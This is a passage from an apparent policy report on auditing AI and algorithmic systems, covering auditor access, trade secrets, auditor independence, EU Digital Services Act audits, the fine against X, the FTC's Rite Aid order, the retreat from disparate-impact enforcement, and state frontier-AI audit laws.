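Auditors can learn different things from access to documents, code, training data and staff. Training data can show where a bias came from. Internal test reports show what the company already knew and how it responded, so the auditor can concentrate on what the company did not test. Interviews help where nobody wrote the reasons down. For the sifting tool, an auditor could learn from the employer's records and managers why it asks for a licence, which no number of test applications would reveal.

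| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | That the system fails on particular inputs | Whether other inputs also cause failures, and why |
| Model internals | Whether directed attacks or further training expose hidden failures | What the company knew, and which decisions caused the problem |
| Documents, data and staff | What the company tested, knew and decided | Whether the system in use behaves as the records describe |

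The access an audit needs depends on the target. Checking a limit on selection rates requires the employer's real decisions, and the model's weights would add little. A rule that a model must withstand determined attackers is hard to check without internal access, since the attackers may be better equipped than the auditor. Casper and colleagues ask auditors always to disclose what access they had. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether "no problems found" followed a week of chatting with the product or months of work inside the company.

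As of early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Auditors have seen somewhat more since then. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes much wider access, covering meeting notes, incident reports, records of computing use and versions of models without their safeguards. If a company withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, as financial auditors already can. Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, which would benefit from more demand for such audits, but the rule on withheld evidence seems sound because without it a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

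### Trade secrets

Companies have a real interest in limiting access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the more auditors can see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. A leak could help competitors and, for some models, criminals.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to let auditors test a model without giving them a copy. The company can run the auditor's tests on its own computers and return only the results. It can also give the auditor a mock version for designing tests, then run those tests on the real model. For the most sensitive work, auditors can use a secure room at the company's offices. Letting outsiders examine dangerous technology has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

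These methods are still immature for AI. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both the model and the auditor's questions, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Companies and auditors will also disagree about which requests are safe. A small portion of a model's weights may reveal little, while some measurements that look harmless could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Someone other than the company has to settle these disputes, because otherwise the company could refuse any awkward request by claiming a trade secret.

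Auditors can see confidential material and still publish their conclusions. In one case, METR read the full version of a company's safety document and then stated publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. A law could give auditors the same role, so that the public would at least learn whether a company was withholding trade secrets or unfavorable information.

American law gives legislators a reason to specify in advance what they will publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had a much weaker claim over data it submitted when the law already provided for disclosure.

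### The free-speech objection

A company can also object to the report itself, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. American courts are more lenient when governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows that the First Amendment can limit what states require companies to disclose. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court concluded that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce them.

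An impact ratio calculated by a fixed formula looks much more like factual disclosure than an essay on whether the company considers its model socially harmful, which looks more like the California reports. Courts have not settled where most AI audits fall between these, but a law is probably safer if it asks for defined measurements and as little opinion as possible. Outcome targets have an advantage because they regulate what the company does. For example, an inspector can check a limit on a tool's error rate from records, without making the company publish a statement about itself.

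### Protecting outside auditors

A journalist or academic who tests a product without permission may break the company's terms of use. These may forbid automated accounts, false profiles or attempts to get around safeguards, and many audits need at least one of these. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising.

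Auditors in the United States probably face less risk of prosecution than they used to. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms of use would not by itself be a crime under the main federal law against computer hacking. But a company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop a small organisation.

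One remedy is a company promise or a law that protects researchers who test systems in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but not for those who cause harm through carelessness. Official test accounts cannot always replace this protection, because some tests require the auditor to look like an ordinary customer. For example, special treatment would spoil a test of whether a company notices someone spreading a harmful task across several accounts.

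The EU gives outsiders more access to data from very large platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data to study certain serious risks. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator makes the final decision, a protection the American researchers lacked when Facebook shut them out.

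### An audit that meets the standard can still miss the point

Access and independence do not help much if the standard requires too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, the study of probabilistic genotyping software, shows in detail how this happens. The software interprets DNA mixtures by comparing how well the evidence fits two explanations, one in which the suspect contributed DNA and one in which the suspect did not. American prosecutors use the results in criminal trials.

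A forensic laboratory must test the software before using it in cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* treats these tests as audits and examines five reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs, against a standard that a forensic science body published in 2020. It finds that all five could count as compliant under a generous reading of the standard. Only one laboratory claimed to comply. Three had finished their reports before the standard existed, so laboratories could apparently meet it without changing what they already did.

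The most important gap concerns the people who use the software. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the result wrong. In one New York City audit, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number in their tests, which no analyst knows in a real case. Those tests therefore covered only the program, although courts rely on the program and the analyst together.

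The standard allowed this because its instructions to "address" accuracy and to evaluate what users enter were in separate clauses. A laboratory could follow both without measuring how users' mistakes affected accuracy.

The audits also lacked clear criteria for failure. Maryland's laboratory reported that the software had performed as expected, although it wrongly pointed away from a true contributor in up to 16% of some kinds of test. The laboratory had not stated beforehand what error rate would be too high. None of the five audits used the errors it found to rule out particular kinds of sample. Judges have excluded results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had tested, but a defendant has less basis for seeking exclusion if the laboratory never sets a limit.

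The five voluntarily published reports on one program may not represent the roughly 90 American laboratories that use it, and an official assessor might read the standard more strictly. Two of the five researchers also regularly testify as experts in cases involving such software. But anyone can compare the quoted requirements with the reports and see the vague wording.

The forensic standards body had followed formal rules on openness, balance and consensus, but these did not prevent the problem. The study recommends that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum amount of testing and any steps that must come first. It also recommends involving people with opposing interests, such as defence lawyers, in the drafting. A hiring standard on these lines would require the auditor to measure selection at the employer's cut-off, rather than just "consider" the cut-off. The auditor would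 have to include a stated minimum number of applicants and record in advance what result would count as a failure.

### Who checks the auditors

Proposals for organising the AI auditing profession disagree about whom to trust. Lam and colleagues model theirs on financial auditing. Trained and accredited auditors would check a system against public criteria, reach a clear verdict and publish at least part of the result. The client could pay the auditor if strong rules limited conflicts of interest.

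In the version of an audit that Lam and colleagues develop most fully, the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too involved to judge them. That concern is fair, but this arrangement leaves the measurement with the party that gains most from a good result. Gujarat's solution was to have someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. An AI regulator could do the same whether the company or the auditor ran the original test.

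*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which Raji co-wrote, puts more weight on auditors who do not work for the company. It proposes a national audit oversight board to accredit them and help them get access. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call for mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. They would also formalise the evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation.

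The financial audit model suits well-defined questions, such as whether a tool's impact ratio is at least 0.8, but open-ended investigation still needs outsiders. Accredited firms could do routine checks, and registered outsiders could get data to investigate what those checks missed.

Requiring registration is risky because a government could silence a newspaper that tests products by withdrawing its approval. It would be safer to let anyone test a product from outside and require registration only for extra access and legal protection. A state register that only lists auditors would provide neither the access nor the protection.

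Accreditation also raises the question of who oversees the accreditor. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who warned of a "regress of mistrust" in which each layer of checking needs another layer to check it. American financial auditing has had an oversight board since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI, which would add most if it reopened a random sample of audits and repeated the important measurements. If it reviewed only paperwork, it could approve audits like the five genotyping reports.

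### The price of independence

Making auditors independent costs money, and the flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300 per plant. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, but the benefits would still exceed the costs even if they were much smaller.

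Audits of advanced AI are far more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades them from one to four, with higher grades relying less on the company's word. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest grade, $1 million or more for the next, and several million dollars a year for the top two, which are not yet feasible. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million 0.2% of that revenue, but a start-up might be unable to pay for one.

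The shortage of experts is harder to fix with money. Perhaps a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate the safety of advanced models. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Recent employees of the company could do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. These are reasonable compromises, though a former employee who does a crucial test may influence the result more than the person who signs the report.

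Rules from financial auditing do not always fit the small market for AI audits. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. To keep every client below 10%, an auditor needs more than ten clients, and few companies build the most advanced models. An auditor that specializes in these models would have to take other work or get an exemption. Too many exemptions would recreate the dependence the rule is supposed to prevent, while too few could leave the audits to firms that do not understand the technology.

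The strictest safeguards are probably most useful where nobody can easily repeat the auditor's work. Many firms can calculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool, so an agency could assign auditors at random for a fixed fee and recalculate a sample of their ratios from the employers' original records. It would not need elaborate rules about each auditor's background. For the most advanced models, a regulator might choose an auditor from a short list, appoint it for several years and pay it from a levy on developers. A second team could then review the most important judgements, but it would need to see the same confidential evidence, which would raise the cost of the audit and the risk of a leak.

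## What happens after a bad result

When an auditor reports a problem, the company may only have to publish the report, or it may have to withdraw the system. The outcome depends mostly on which law the finding falls under and who can enforce that law. The table lists the main consequences, starting with the mildest.

| Consequence | Who must act | By when | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company | Large EU platforms: three months after receiving the audit | None, since the duty applies whatever the result |
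| Recommendations | The company, which adopts them or explains its refusal | Large EU platforms: one month | An auditor's opinion that is not fully positive |
| Corrective plan | The company drafts it and the regulator approves it | X in 2025: 90 working days | A regulator's decision that the company broke a specific rule |
| Order to change or withdraw a system | The company | The date in the order | A proven breach, or the company's consent |
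| Fine | The company | The date in the decision | In the EU, a breach that was intentional or negligent |
| Private lawsuit | The person harmed | US hiring cases: usually a complaint to the EEOC within 180 or 300 days | That a particular practice caused the harm or disparity |

Publication and recommendations require only an audit report. For the other four, somebody has to prove that the company broke a law, unless the company settles.

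### The yearly audit of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act provides for nearly all of these consequences. At least once a year, very large platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor to check whether they meet their obligations under the Act. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the auditor must also recommend improvements (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits set out how a platform must verify its auditor's skills and independence (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*), so the platform makes the first check on whether its own auditor is independent.

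The platform must promptly send the report to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is based. It must also write an "audit implementation report" responding to the recommendations (IEU Monitoring describes both steps). Article 37 of the Act gives the platform one month to respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken.

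After a negative audit, the Commission decides whether to go further, because the audit does not automatically trigger enforcement. It can demand documents, inspect the company's offices and open formal proceedings. If it finds an intentional or negligent breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties until the company complies. Users can also claim compensation for damage they suffered because of a breach.

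### What the published audits found

The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Some auditors subdivide the negative conclusions. The 2025 audit of Google's app store, published by Google (2025), separates them into partial compliance where Google had already fixed the problem or planned to, other partial compliance, and outright non-compliance.

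Nearly every platform has received a negative overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, written by staff of the audit firm KPMG, reports that of the 19 services audited in 2024, only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions. In 2025, 21 of the 23 audited services published on time. Of those 21, 19 received negative opinions, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

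Those results look worse than the audits themselves. KPMG (2026) calculates that only 6% of conclusions in the second year were negative, down from 11%, while 79% were positive, up from 72%. Both sets of figures can be right. If a report contained 40 conclusions and each had an independent 6% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.94⁴⁰ = 0.92

The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a service with one late report gets the same grade as one that breaks half the rules. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, says the most common problems concerned terms and conditions, the handling of users' reports of illegal content, and transparency reports.

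The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may not mean that platforms improved. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100% in each year, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If auditors give no conclusion on the obligations that platforms are most likely to have breached, the negative share falls even if no platform changes anything.

### How auditors chose their criteria

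Auditors have often stayed silent in this way. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews how the first 19 audits handled Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health. The Act sets no benchmark for doing this well. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. They mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and most of their conclusions were positive.

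For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. At least three auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do such an assessment. None of them named a feature that the platform should have assessed, because that would have required the auditor to decide how large an impact is critical. The platforms therefore largely set the standard by which their auditors judged them.

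X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on these articles. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people, and had treated it purely as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy also created risks.

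The auditors also disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation under investigation, since the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Auditors followed this advice for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reason has some merit, but an auditor could state what it had found and add that the Commission might know more. Albert suspects that the firms also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

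X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. In the second year it hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Albert infers that X wanted a more deferential auditor. X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly. But only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors that year, and nothing in the Act prevented X from replacing its harshest critic.

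### The Commission's use of an audit against X

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data.

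The decision relied on an audit only as supporting evidence. The Act requires platforms to make their advertising archive searchable, reliable and available through an API, which lets other software query the data directly. X argued that its 2024 audit had reached a positive conclusion on the archive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) states that such a conclusion does not bind the Commission, and it cites findings from the same audit as evidence against X. The auditor had tried the API and received an error message, which the decision says "alone points to a lack of compliance". The auditor had also found the search results too difficult for an average user.

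The auditor's observations were more useful to the Commission than the auditor's grade because they described the test and the error. A report with only the word "positive" would have helped X.

Most of the proof came from other sources. The Commission ran its own trials and found that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that its system could deliver in 15. A French researcher had recorded advertisements that X showed to 151 users. In a random sample of 250 of these advertisements, only 58% appeared in the archive. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points, so at least a third of the recorded advertisements were probably missing.

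X objected that another outside study, by the Mozilla Foundation and the research group CheckFirst, was not designed to assess legal compliance. The European Commission answered that it may use any relevant evidence, whatever its original purpose. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely design their tests around a statute.

X also complained that the Commission had never issued guidance on the archive. The Commission replied that the rule applied directly, even without guidance. That was a reasonable answer for a duty to provide a searchable tool, but it would be much less convincing for the duty to reduce systemic risks. At the time of the fine, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken that duty.

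X still had to correct the archive after it was fined. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* sets out the timetable. X had 60 working days to say how it would change the blue ticks and 90 to submit a plan for the archive and researchers' access. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a date for carrying out the plan. About six months could pass before X had an approved plan, on top of the two years the Commission had taken to reach its decision. The Act requires such a plan to include independent audits of whether the company is carrying it out.

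Outsiders would not normally learn how the Commission weighed an audit. The Commission did not publish its decision on X, which the US House Judiciary Committee released in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that the Commission presumes the evidence in its investigations is confidential. Auditors would write more useful reports if they could see which tests persuaded the Commission.

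### Recommendations that companies accept

A regulator can also do the audit itself. Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited companies that sell AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff, then gave each company a private report.

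The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partly accepted the other 3%. X, by contrast, had refused FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Companies probably took the ICO's advice more seriously because the ICO can fine them, as it had fined TikTok. Companies that volunteer for an audit are also likely to be more cooperative than average.

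A company can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. The ICO went back to certain companies with serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. It did not report how many recommendations they had completed. It also did not name the companies, so an employer cannot tell whether its own supplier was among them.

The serious problems included tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. One supplier had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because the tool gave managers only rough grades, but said it would usually be inadequate where software makes the decision. Many suppliers already used the four-fifths rule as a minimum, though no British law required it.

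Several suppliers guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names to check for bias. The ICO told them to stop relying on these guesses because they were too inaccurate and the companies often had no lawful basis for creating this information. Colorado's draft test for insurers would require a similar estimate, so an auditor who follows it could break British data protection law.

### The order against Rite Aid

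The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went much further against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Its staff followed customers whom the system had wrongly matched, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, according to the FTC's December 2023 complaint. The FTC says that in one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single photograph, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

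No audit had exposed the problems with Rite Aid's software, and the lack of testing was part of the case. The complaint alleged that the company had not checked the software's accuracy before using it, had not tracked false matches afterwards, and had filled its database with poor-quality photographs. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

Rite Aid settled, so the FTC never had to prove these claims at trial. The proposed order barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms built with them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. If it later used a similar system, it had to warn customers, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if the company could not control the risks. Because Rite Aid was bankrupt, the order needed approval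 from the bankruptcy court as well as a federal district court.

The order sets no maximum rate of false matches. A regulator can enforce a ban without one, since it only has to check whether the cameras are still running the software. A maximum would matter after the five-year ban ends, when someone has to decide whether a new system's risks are under control.

### Why a finding needs a legal basis

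Auditors can measure almost any difference between groups, but a regulator can act only on a breach of a law it enforces. The FTC's case against Rite Aid relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A false accusation of theft fits this test well because customers did not know about the system and could not avoid it.

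Under its current policy, the FTC would not bring a claim based on the racial difference in false matches alone. Under the previous administration, the agency had begun to argue that discrimination could itself be unfair under Section 5, but it withdrew that argument in August 2026. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announces that the agency will bring no discrimination claims under Section 5. It will also bring no disparate-impact claims, which are based on unequal results without proof of intent to discriminate, under any law. The statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods.

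If the FTC brought its case over Rite Aid's cameras today, it would have to rely on the false accusations and the lack of testing, which it could probably still do. But an audit that found only a gap between groups, without evidence that the system injured particular customers, would now give the FTC nothing to enforce.

A regulator that changes its view of the law can also weaken remedies that companies have already accepted. The FTC agreed to relax some obligations in earlier settlements involving three car dealers, because it had based those cases on statistical disparities. Its announcement does not mention Rite Aid.

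### The federal retreat from disparate-impact liability

The FTC was one of the last federal agencies to change policy after the executive order of April 2025. On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026.

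The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its lending rules in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). After the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that June, the government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. By October the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

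The government may also collect less of the data needed to compare groups. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforce. *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026) describes the vote. Audits of hiring tools could continue without these reports because they use applicant records, but an agency would find it harder to decide which employers to examine first.

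Some of these changes would be easier to reverse than others. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, a future FTC could vote to replace its policy statement, whereas the consumer bureau would have to make a new rule.

### Who can still bring a claim

The agencies have changed their own conduct, but they can't repeal statutes. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) stresses that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can usually sue within 90 days after the agency closes it. The applicant would then have to pay for the experts and gather the hiring data that the EEOC might otherwise have obtained.

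The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) points out that private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. When an agency drops these claims, nobody else can bring them. If an auditor found that a hospital's software gave Black patients less care, with no sign of intentional discrimination, a federal agency whose rules covered disparate impact could once have acted on that finding under Title VI.

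Housing law is the strongest remaining federal basis for enforcement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department has proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules, but Consumer Finance Monitor explains that this would not overturn the ruling. Meta agreed to its court-supervised targets under the same Act. The Justice Department could still seek similar targets from another company, but is unlikely to under the present administration.

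State laws also remain, and some states have strengthened theirs. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in 2025. The same year, Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. New York, California and Illinois have laws that could support similar cases. A national company can therefore still face a claim over an unequal result, but whether it does may depend on where the applicant lives.

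### What this does to targets based on group differences

The retreat affects outcome targets more than audits. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, so an audit that finds a ratio of 0.73 is still evidence. But it rejects government pressure to change the ratio. It criticises the EEOC's rules on affirmative action for encouraging employers to adjust their workforce until they reach a racial target, which it calls "the hallmark of a quota". A legal minimum impact ratio by race would face the same criticism.

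The opinion goes further and argues that a change that doesn't mention race is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, an employer that retrained its sifting tool to raise the ratio from 0.73 to 0.80 could be liable to the applicants who lost out. Courts may not accept this argument, which rests partly on a dissent by one Supreme Court judge.

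The Supreme Court decided a narrower case in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Court ruled against the city because New Haven lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using the results. The Court also said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they use it. Correcting a tool before using it on applicants therefore seems much safer than changing their results afterwards.

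An audit could supply the strong basis in evidence, but an impact ratio alone would not be enough, because an employer with a low ratio can still win a Title VII case. Employers that stop measuring could still face private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion is no "free pass" to stop monitoring.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by setting limits that apply to everyone. For example, a law could limit the share of false alerts from face recognition to 5% in each store. A chain that averaged 4% would still have to correct any store that reached 12%. Such a limit would probably have caught the pattern that the FTC alleged at Rite Aid, without requiring anyone to count customers by race. In the health-care case, a rule requiring the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost would also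 have narrowed the gap without mentioning race.

This works less well for hiring, where no selection rate is right for every job and wrongful rejections are hard to observe. Applying the same limit to every group can also leave a large gap between groups. If the maximum error rate is 5%, a system with error rates of 1% for one group and 5% for another would pass. Targets for age differences are in a stronger legal position than targets for racial differences, because the opinion expressly does not address age discrimination law.

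### Staff and expertise

Even a regulator with a clear law needs people who can test a system. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, a branch of the US Commerce Department, says that regulators' tools and capacities have fallen behind AI. According to a list it quotes, many agencies lack the power to make companies keep data, code and models, the power to demand those materials, the technical ability to audit them, and the authority to set rules for their use.

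An agency that lacks any one of these can fail to act on a sound audit. If the company has deleted the version the auditor tested, even a skilled engineer cannot repeat the test. If the agency has the files but no engineers, it has to accept the company's explanation of them. New York City's department had access to published audits and still missed most of the potential problems.

Agencies also need enough members to make decisions. The EEOC has had a quorum only since 27 October 2025, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Scraps Internal Voting Procedures* (2026). The FTC has five seats, but only two commissioners voted on its new policy. The American agencies chose to retreat, though, and more staff would not have changed that.

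The European Commission has wider powers and charges large platforms a fee for their supervision, but it must still choose its cases. If 21 audit reports each contained 40 conclusions and 6% were negative, the Commission would receive about 50 negative conclusions a year. It took two years to decide on three breaches by one company. It could move faster if auditors reported the inputs, results and dates of their tests in a common form, so that its staff could repeat the most serious ones first. It could also require auditors to reach conclusions on obligations under investigation, where a second set of tests would save it the most work.

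## Audit laws for developers of the most capable models

Three American states now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California passed its law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. Only Illinois requires audits, which start in 2028, and none of the three laws appears to set a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

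### What each law requires

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks a promise in its framework.

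New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a core template. The New York penalty in the table comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Start | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
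| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | State criteria due by January 2028 | The state designates expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one | None for developers |
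| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Auditors register with the state | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

The Illinois audit applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law requires an independent auditor, but the developer hires the auditor, which makes it a contracted auditor. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

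The fines are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, and a thorough audit of an advanced model may cost $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit could therefore pay about as much in fines as it saved, if the Attorney General counted this as a single violation. Skipping audits would still be a poor long-term plan because later violations carry a higher fine, and the bad publicity would probably cost more than the audit or the fine.

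California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors instead of developers. Nobody in California has to undergo an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out such a requirement. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

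AB 1405 goes further because it is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, no unregistered person may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version apparently allows it as soon as the following week.

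A compulsory registry could threaten outside auditors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. But if the same definition applies under AB 1405, a newspaper that tests a chatbot through its public website should not need to register.

### What the auditor compares the company with

Under these laws, auditors mostly check a company against a document it wrote itself. Carahsoft's summary of the Illinois law describes an audit of compliance with the developer's framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it more broadly as an audit of the developer's compliance. The broader audit would also cover duties such as reporting incidents on time, but auditors would still judge most of the company's safety work against its framework.

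Audits under California's SB 813 also check a company against its own framework, but indirectly. They assess compliance with state law, and the main state law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, requires a company to follow its framework. An earlier draft of SB 813 would also have let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits that phrase, although the agency must still convene working groups to identify standards.

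The law does require a framework to cover certain topics. In Illinois, the framework must address risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 53 also requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, though the developer can do so without adopting them.

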